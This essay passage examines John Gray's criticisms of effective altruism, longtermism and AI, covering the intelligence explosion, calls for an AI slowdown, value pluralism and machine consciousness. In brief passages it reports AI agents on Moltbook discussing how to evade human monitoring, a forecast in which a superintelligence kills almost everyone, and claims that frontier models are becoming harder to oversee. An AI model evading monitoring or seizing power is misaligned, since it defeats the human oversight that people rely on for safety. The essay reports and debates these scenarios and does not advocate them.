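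The best reply to the review comes from the Oxford moral philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*. McMahan names Gray among several critics who treat objections to utilitarianism as objections to the movement. He grants that many of its members are utilitarians but argues that the case for aid does not depend on that theory. Singer originally appealed to what people already believe about the pond, and Peter Unger, who reached a similar conclusion in *Living High and Letting Die*, explicitly denied relying on any moral theory. The *Study Guide Peter Singer's Famine, Affluence, and Morality* also notes that non-utilitarians could accept every premise of Singer's argument.

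It doesn't justify the ideal of doing the *most* good, however. The pond example shows that people must help when they can do so while sacrificing little. It doesn't show that they must keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it helped anyone else. Singer admits that he and his wife, who give away about a third of their income, are far from that point. But most of the movement's practical work depends on a much weaker principle. Someone who has already decided to spend $100,000 on curing blindness should cure more people rather than fewer, other things being equal. Gray gives no reason to reject this, and a donor can accept it while also spending money on her children and the opera.

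McMahan also complains that Gray keeps citing what "most people" think as though that settled the matter. Slave drivers, too, acted in line with what most people in their day thought. Gray can't easily reject this objection, since he accepts that abolition was an improvement. In the same review, he agrees with Singer that current moral thinking pays too little attention to suffering on factory farms.

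### The guard at Auschwitz

Gray borrows his most powerful argument from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who made it in the 1970s. Utilitarians hold people responsible for the evils they fail to prevent as well as for those they commit. Williams objected that this would make people abandon their deepest commitments whenever doing so would produce better results, and so destroy their integrity. In his best-known example, a man called George can take a job in a chemical weapons factory, which would go against his values but lead to a better outcome.

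Singer considers a worse case, in which a guard at Auschwitz believes, correctly, that if he refused to serve, someone else, perhaps more brutal, would replace him. Singer concludes that strictly utilitarian effective altruists would have to accept that at least some of the guards were not acting wrongly. Gray replies that people who would refuse to serve, even to prevent greater suffering, have made no mistake in reasoning. They are refusing to take part in something they believe is wrong in itself, and Gray says "so much the worse for utilitarianism" if it requires them to give up that belief.

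Gray is surely right about the guard, but the example supports a limit on what people may do to others in pursuit of good results. Effective altruists can accept such a limit and still pay for eye surgery. Singer describes the movement's values as consequentialist, "but not strictly so".

Earning to give is a more difficult case, because it encourages people to judge a career by how much money it makes. In 2012, according to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, MacAskill urged a student named Sam Bankman-Fried to take this path. Bankman-Fried later ran the crypto exchange FTX, which became one of the movement's biggest funders before going bankrupt in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. A rule against stealing customers' money, whatever good it might do, would have served the movement better than any calculation.

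Williams's objection also concerns what happens to a person who lives for the general good. Singer thinks effective altruists have answered it by example, since they live by their core conviction more fully than most people live by theirs. Gray thinks their detachment is the alienation Williams described, because they have to see their own lives as means to the greatest good. One of Singer's examples, Julia Wise, used to ask in the grocery shop whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman needed a vaccine for her child. She sensibly solved that problem by fixing a sum to give away and spending the rest as she liked. But she also decided that she could have children partly because she would be "of more use to the world" as a parent than as a broken-down altruist. Gray's complaint seems right here. Wanting a child is a good enough reason to have one, and it is odd to have to justify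 the choice by its effect on the world's total welfare.

McMahan objects that if my own projects can excuse me from saving a stranger, they should also excuse me from the duty not to kill her when killing her would matter just as much to those projects. Gray could answer that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, as most people believe. That is reasonable, but nobody's projects excuse leaving the child in the pond, and the answer leaves open how much the duty to save requires.

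### Comte's church

Gray thinks Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher who coined the word "altruism", is a forgotten forerunner of the movement. Comte founded positivism, the doctrine that only science gives real knowledge and that ethics should become a branch of science. Moral questions would then have answers as definite as those of chemistry, and anyone who disagreed with them would be ignorant or irrational. Positivism influenced George Eliot and the social theorist Herbert Spencer. Comte also founded a church, whose daily rituals included touching the parts of the skull where phrenologists located the altruistic impulses.

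Gray sees the same doctrine in Singer's statement that there are "objective answers" to the question of which cause is best. The parallel is weaker than it sounds, because Singer was arguing against a firm of philanthropy advisers that had declared it obvious that no such answers exist. He told his audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the firm's position might be tenable in the end, but that someone would have to defend it. In his Oxford lecture, Singer also separates measurement from value judgement, which Comte wanted to merge. He calls measuring what an aid programme achieves a scientific task, but says the idea of "improving the world" assumes a view about what counts as an improvement.

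Gray notes another difference between Comte and Singer, which supports his argument. Comte didn't expect reasoning alone to make people altruistic, so he gave them rituals. Singer relies much more on argument and even regards strong empathy as a possible obstacle, because people give more when they see a picture of one sick child than when they see eight. If Comte's church failed despite its ceremonies and appeals to feeling, a movement with fewer of either might be expected to fail sooner.

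Gray ended the review by predicting that effective altruism would follow Comte's church into history as one of "the follies of philosophy." More than eleven years later, that has not happened. By 2025 some 10,000 people had pledged through Giving What We Can to donate at least a tenth of their income. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), had made more than $4 billion in grants by then. Still, 10,000 is a small number for an ideal that Singer hoped would spread across the world, and much of the money comes from a few very rich donors who could change their minds. Positivism also took decades to fade, and Comte's motto, "Order and Progress", is still on the Brazilian flag. Gray set no date, so his prediction may yet come true, but so far the evidence is against it.

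If the movement does fail, it may be because foreign aid can strengthen dictators, an objection Gray left out of his review. McMahan was not persuaded by the philosophers' criticisms but found some economists' criticisms, including Angus Deaton's, "quite forceful". When foreign donors pay for clinics, a dictator can spend his own revenue on soldiers, and the aid may ease popular discontent just enough to keep him in power. Singer takes this danger seriously but does not think it arises everywhere. He cites a remote region of Nepal where the government had done little for years but began to invest after a foreign-funded hospital opened. The objection would have suited Gray, who told Cowen that people repeatedly bring about the opposite of what they want.

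### A million years ahead

MacAskill later came to believe that the people with most at stake are those not yet born. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes the case for longtermism. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, gives its three premises:

1. Future people count.
2. There could be lots of them.
3. We can make their lives go better.

MacAskill maintains that nobody has to be a utilitarian to accept these claims. He supports the first with the example of a hiker who drops broken glass on a path. If a child will cut herself on it, it makes no difference whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. He asks readers only to agree that future strangers matter significantly, not to care about them as much as their own families. Similarly, The Daily Eudemon's *The New Moral Mathematics* argues that adding up well-being belongs to the part of ethics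 concerned with charity, even if it may not be the whole of ethics.

Gray appears to have published no review of MacAskill's book and no article on the collapse of FTX. But he told Cowen in the 2023 Conversations with Tyler interview that effective altruists reason unsoundly when they extrapolate millions of years ahead, because "far too much" of it is speculative. The rest of his view on whether doing good can be calculated must be inferred from what he has said on other subjects.

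Gray doesn't need to deny the first premise. He told Cowen that he would give up his life only for someone or something he loved, and certainly not for humanity, but MacAskill's version of the premise leaves room for such attachments. Gray could also accept the second premise but doubt that more people would make the future more valuable. In the same interview, he compared a world of 100 billion people living good lives, with no other species left, to one with far fewer people and a thriving biosphere. He preferred the world with fewer people, and followed John Stuart Mill in thinking the other almost not worth living in.

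MacAskill, by contrast, defends a view close to the Total View, which holds that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Plant points out that many philosophers reject this, because they think morality favours making existing people happier but is neutral about creating new happy people. If they are right, the billions who might never exist give us little reason to act. So MacAskill's broken glass example doesn't depend on utilitarianism, but his argument that future people give us a reason to prevent extinction needs something much closer to it.

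Gray's views conflict most directly with the third premise. In *The human era is ending* (2023), an essay on artificial intelligence, he repeats his objection to Harari that humanity is not an agent. On this view, "we" cannot steer the future, and even if we could, we would not agree on which lives were better. MacAskill can fairly reply to the first point that a donor or a government can fund vaccine research without waiting for humanity to act, just as an individual can give to the poor without waiting for the world economy to change. The disagreement about values matters more when someone tries to determine the character of a whole civilisation.

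Gray and MacAskill disagree less about moral progress than they seem to. Neither thinks it is inevitable, and MacAskill argues that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. They differ over how long a gain can last. MacAskill judges a change by multiplying its significance, its persistence and its contingency, which is how differently things would have gone without it. He suspects that civilisation can be shaped now but will soon become fixed in whatever form people leave it, whereas Gray does not expect it to become fixed.

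If a political reform has a 10% chance of being undone each century, it has about a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.9^10), but less than one chance in 30,000 of lasting ten thousand (0.9^100). On average it lasts about a thousand years, so taking a million-year view adds almost nothing. Plant makes a related point about the abolition of slavery. Even if the campaigners brought it forward by 300 years, which he thinks is generous, that is a very short time by MacAskill's standards.

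Extinction is different, because nobody can reverse it. Suppose, again pessimistically, that humanity runs a 10% risk of dying out every century. Preventing extinction now would still add about ten centuries on average. With a population of ten billion that replaces itself roughly once a century, that is about 100 billion lives. On Gray's pessimistic view of progress, longtermists have a smaller future to protect, but it would still contain more than ten times as many people as are alive today.

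Most of what MacAskill recommends in practice, such as preparing for pandemics and preventing wars, would make sense to someone who looked only a few decades ahead. Gray prefers to look fifty or a hundred years ahead at most. When Cowen asked what he would do with a billion dollars, Gray chose animal conservation, focusing on complex species such as gorillas and tigers, which wars, poaching or disease could wipe out. But extinction is permanent, so Gray too would be spending his money to prevent a loss that could last millions of years.

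## Can anyone steer artificial intelligence, and can it save us?

Many longtermists think artificial intelligence is the most likely cause of human extinction this century. Gray expects at least some people to survive, but he doesn't doubt that AI is powerful. His fullest statements on the subject are two reviews for the *New Statesman*. In August 2023 he reviewed *Our Final Invention*, a warning about AI by the film-maker James Barrat. In April 2026, in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, he reviewed Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. He wrote that AI systems were by then "fast passing the point where humans can understand or control them."

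The 2023 review starts with I. J. Good, a mathematician who broke codes at Bletchley Park during the war. In 1965 Good imagined a machine, now called a superintelligence, that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought human survival depended on starting it soon. By 1998 he wanted to replace "survival" with "extinction", because he thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. Gray agrees with Good's later view about competition.

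In the 2023 review, his main fear was that people would retreat from real life into simulations and replace troublesome human companions with virtual ones. By the 2026 review, his concern was work. He thinks AI will displace translators, solicitors and accountants as the tractor displaced farm labourers, only much faster, and that the result may be mass poverty and a new revolutionary politics. He had also become more opposed to opting out. In 2023 he allowed that some societies might do without AI, but in 2026 he saw more dignity in being a player than in "vainly trying to exit the game."

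### Who could call a halt?

Both reviews repeat Gray's earlier objection to Harari that humanity is not an agent. "There is no species-wide agent that could guide new technologies," Gray wrote in 2023, only multitudes of people with conflicting values and purposes. He had already made this argument in *Straw Dogs*. Prospect's *John Gray's challenge to liberals* (2023) quotes a passage from the book in which he calls the belief that our species can master its destiny "faith, not science", and asks why anyone should expect this of humans when nobody expects it of whales or gorillas.

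*The New Leviathans* (2023) describes the agents that do exist. The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people should submit to a powerful sovereign in return for safety. Gray argues that today's states want more than that and have become "engineers of souls" who struggle to control thought and language. According to Prospect, he finds that Xi Jinping's China owes more to Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which an unseen guard could watch every inmate, than to Confucius, and that the West has grown more like China. Such states have reason to want AI, both to watch their own subjects and to keep up with their rivals. But a government that uses AI for surveillance is steering it, at least within its own borders. Gray's argument therefore shows that nobody steers AI as a whole, though a few governments and companies could still have a great deal of control over it.

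Unlike whales, those few could also make an agreement. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world stopped making about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covered. Around 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell. All this happened without a species-wide agent, so the absence of a "we" doesn't make it impossible to control a technology.

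The treaty did have advantages that an agreement on AI would lack. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were available at a bearable price, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A country that cheated saved only a little money on goods such as refrigerators, while one that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a decisive weapon. There is also no harmless substitute for superintelligence. These differences support Gray's pessimism better than the argument about humanity does, and he makes the point himself when he says that commercial and geopolitical rivalry rule out a pause.

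Events since April have tested his view. Gray praised Hassabis for declining to sign a 2023 open letter that called for a pause, and for rejecting "the illusory prospect" of curbing AI's development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the leading companies to slow down. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Hassabis wrote that evening that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had already agreed, so four rivals had endorsed the same course within nine hours. Hassabis had also proposed an industry-funded body to test the most advanced models, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. At the end of November, he backed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

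Gray's portrait of Hassabis was slightly inaccurate even in April, since Gray himself mentions in his review that Hassabis wanted an international body to coordinate the last steps to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Hassabis evidently sees no contradiction between competing to build AI and asking for rules.

The rules do not yet exist, however. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia want each company to set its own pace. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups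 cannot. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Meanwhile, frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Amodei concedes much of what Gray says about rivalry. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those of authoritarian states, above all China. He proposes, among other things, waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. If the American lead were nine months and China did not wait as well, these delays would use up the lead after three to four and a half generations of models. The delays would give safety researchers useful time, but would not replace an agreement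 with China.

As Gray forecast, nobody had imposed a halt as of December 2026. But his 2023 claim that there was "no chance of any pause" was too sweeping. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. A six-week delay at one company is very little, but it shows that competition does not determine every decision.

### Whose problems would it solve?

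Hassabis hopes that AGI will deal with problems too complicated for human brains. He and his colleague Mustafa Suleyman argued in DeepMind's business plan that society faced problems beyond human capabilities, from stabilising capitalism to feeding a growing population. (Gray dates the plan to 2020, but the founders set up the company in 2010.) Gray answers that they took for granted what the problems were. After the crash of 2008, some people wanted to stabilise capitalism and others to replace it. A rising divorce rate may be a sign of family breakdown or of women's freedom to leave. Legal assisted dying may respect people's choices, or it may devalue lives that others think not worth living. Gray argues that more intelligence will not settle such questions because "conflicts of values are not technically soluble problems."

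This applies his value pluralism to AI, and it is a strong argument against expecting a machine to work out the one correct policy. But AI can still do a great deal. Gray credits Hassabis's team with solving a 50-year problem in biology, predicting the shapes of proteins, which people could recognise as a problem without agreeing on moral questions such as divorce.

Technical advances can also shrink a moral conflict without resolving it. In the early 2000s, scientists who needed embryonic stem cells had to destroy human embryos to get them, and some people opposed this as wrong. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, and researchers soon did the same with human cells. The two sides still disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, but much less research depended on destroying embryos. Cheap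 clean energy might similarly reduce some conflicts between economic growth and protecting the climate. Better pain relief would do less to reduce the conflict over assisted dying, because some people ask to die for reasons other than pain.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, considers what an AI system should do when people continue to disagree. He argues that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than for the true moral theory. He discusses three ways to find such principles. Designers could look for points on which moral traditions already overlap, such as basic human rights. They could ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and so could not favour themselves. Or they could combine people's actual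 views by voting or a similar method.

Gabriel's starting point is very close to Gray's. According to *Prospect*, Gray rejected the search for a rational consensus on the best way of life in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He favoured a "modus vivendi", terms on which people with different values can live together. An AI system that refuses to help with torture but otherwise leaves adults to their own choices would be a reasonable example of this.

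A pluralist can still object to each of Gabriel's methods. Human rights give little guidance on assisted dying, where the two sides appeal to different rights. People who don't know their place in society may still rank freedom and security differently. Voting can fail to produce any ranking. Suppose Anna wants to put spending on hospitals first, then schools, then police. Ben puts schools first, then police, then hospitals, and Carla puts police first, then hospitals, then schools. A majority then prefers hospitals to schools, schools to police, and police to hospitals. An AI that tried to carry out the will of the majority would face this problem however intelligent it was, because a majority would prefer another option to whichever one it put first.

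Parliaments face the same difficulty and still pass budgets, because the losers mostly accept the procedures for ending an argument. Gabriel's proposal needs only a procedure of this kind, but somebody must have the authority to impose it on the companies that build AI. That requirement raises Gray's doubts about who is in charge again.

### Can a machine be conscious?

Gray thinks machines could have an inner life, a possibility humanists usually deny. He quotes the Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi, who wrote that "we know matter can think because we ourselves are matter that thinks." If consciousness arose from matter once without anyone intending it, Gray sees no reason why it should not arise again in silicon. He thinks resistance to the idea comes from the religious belief that God gave souls only to humans. He answers the objection that feeling requires a living body by saying that an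 octopus has a body very unlike ours and surely has an inner life. He expects that machines will soon acquire felt experience from the metal bodies and sensors of robots.

The argument works against anyone who says that conscious machines are impossible in principle. But matter can also digest food, though most of it doesn't. The fact that some matter thinks doesn't show which other matter does, let alone whether it feels. Today's systems solve very hard problems, so it would be odd to deny that they are intelligent in some sense. Whether they are conscious is a separate question, and Gray moves between the two questions without comment.

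There is better evidence of feeling in an octopus than in a chatbot. An octopus has a large nervous system that evolved, like ours, to keep an animal alive, and it tends its wounds and learns to avoid places where it was hurt. A chatbot has learned from a vast amount of human writing about pain and joy, so it would produce sentences about feelings whether or not it had any. The same is true of the AI agents (programs that act on their own) on the internet forum Moltbook, where Gray reports that they founded a religion and discussed how to evade human monitoring, though he concedes that humans may have interfered. Having sensors isn't enough either, since a modern car has many and few people think it has feelings.

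None of this shows that present systems lack feelings, and it would be rash to be certain. Gray doesn't ask in either review what people would owe a conscious machine. He is interested in the shock to human vanity, which he calls "metaphysical". But if he is right, engineers may soon be able to make machines that suffer, copy them by the million and switch them off.

He turns instead to the scientist James Lovelock, whose Gaia theory treats the Earth as a self-regulating system in which living things help keep the planet habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock presented intelligent machines as the next stage of that system. They would think so much faster than people that we might seem as slow as plants to them, but they too would need a cool planet, and they might look after us as gardeners look after flowers. Gray is obviously sympathetic to this vision, but he should be more suspicious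 of it. When Julian Huxley treated evolution as progress, Gray objected that natural selection has no direction, and the same objection applies to a "next stage" in the life of the planet. Machines that needed cool air could also get it without preserving gorillas or other animals.

### One god or many?

Lovelock's planetary mind also fits poorly with Gray's view that the hope for a single saving superintelligence is left over from monotheism. Gray writes that people who look to AI for salvation are searching for *deus absconditus*, the hidden God. He thinks the real danger is "a pantheon of contending gods" like Homer's, made up of rival systems that serve hostile powers.

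As with transhumanism, an idea's religious ancestry can't show that it is false. Whether one system comes to dominate depends largely on how fast AI improves, and Gray offers no argument about that. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another. If both systems' capability doubles every six months, the leader stays twice as capable as its rival. If self-improving machines cut the doubling time to a week, the same six months would make the leader 2^26, or about 67 million, times as capable. The slow case fits Gray's picture of quarrelling gods, but in the fast case Good's intelligence explosion might leave a single machine with no serious rival.

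Steven Pinker, his old opponent on violence, does offer one. In 2026 Pinker had a long public dispute about AI with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. In one ending of that forecast, a superintelligent system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, is sceptical of such scenarios, and he had already called most of them "preposterous" in September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that intelligence is not a single quantity of power that can be increased without limit. He also argues that much of what such a system needs to know can come only from observation and experiment.

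If Pinker is right, an intelligence explosion would soon run short of facts, and the figure of 67 million would be meaningless. But Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out that Pinker has doubted since 2019 that the models would get much better, and that each generation has improved across many skills at once. A model at OpenAI recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander clearly has the stronger argument about the past. Pinker's point about experiments is still a good one in fields such as medicine, because a machine can prove a theorem by computation alone but has to wait to see whether patients recover.

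Gray and Pinker agree that AI depends on physical resources. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the dispute, Robbins (2026) notes that Pinker treats AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people produce as protection against apocalypse. Gray says that without fresh water and electricity there would be no data centres or super-mind. They draw opposite conclusions because they expect different things of people. Pinker trusts safeguards such as making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Gray expects governments to arm the machines and point them at one another.

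His scenario is a nuclear war fought at machine speed, which would kill billions of people and probably destroy the machines as well. He recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. An automated system might have accepted the warning, or left Petrov no time to question it. Gray can't show that such a war is likelier than the rise of a single dominant machine, but it requires much less speculation, since the missiles and the rivalries already exist. For the same reason, particular governments can reduce the danger without any help from "humanity". The US Treasury secretary said after the Shenzhen meeting that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), reported no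 written statement of the agreement, and an unwritten promise is weak protection.

### Living with the machines

Gray ends his review of Mallaby by saying that AI is not bent on destroying us and that the question is "whether we can learn how to coexist with it." The English writer Paul Kingsnorth gives the opposite advice. In 2009 he co-founded the Dark Mountain Project, which invites writers and artists to imagine stories beyond the myth of progress, according to Resurgence's *Rerouting to find meaning*. He now farms in the west of Ireland and cuts his hay with a scythe. In *Against the Machine* (2025) he attacks the whole technological order, and he connects AI with the Antichrist, as Crisis Magazine's review, *Against the Machine?*, notes.

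Gray (2025), in *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, admires Kingsnorth's book but thinks its remedy would be a disaster. Eight billion people depend on modern farming, shipping and refrigeration, and most would probably die without them. When industrial society broke down in Russia after 1917, he writes, about ten million people died, eight million of them from famine and disease, and the survivors ended up living under Stalin. Staying out of industrialisation is no safer. Japan industrialised after American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1905 it was able to sink a Russian fleet, whereas Tibet stood apart and China invaded it in 1950. Gray prefers what Lovelock called a "sustainable retreat", in which nuclear power and high-tech farming let people take up less of the Earth.

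This argument is convincing about technology in general, but less so about AI. People would starve without tractors, but they lived without chatbots until a few years ago, so they could refuse superintelligence and keep older technology. The example of Tibet is harder to answer, because a country that gave up advanced AI might be unable to defend itself against one that hadn't. But the example supports an agreement between rivals at least as well as it supports competing to develop advanced AI.

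Gray says very little about what coexistence would involve. He is right that nobody could have abolished fire. People have managed to live with it partly through building codes, fire brigades and laws against arson, none of which required the human species to act as one. Similar measures for AI would count as coexistence in any ordinary sense, and they are roughly what Hassabis has been asking for.
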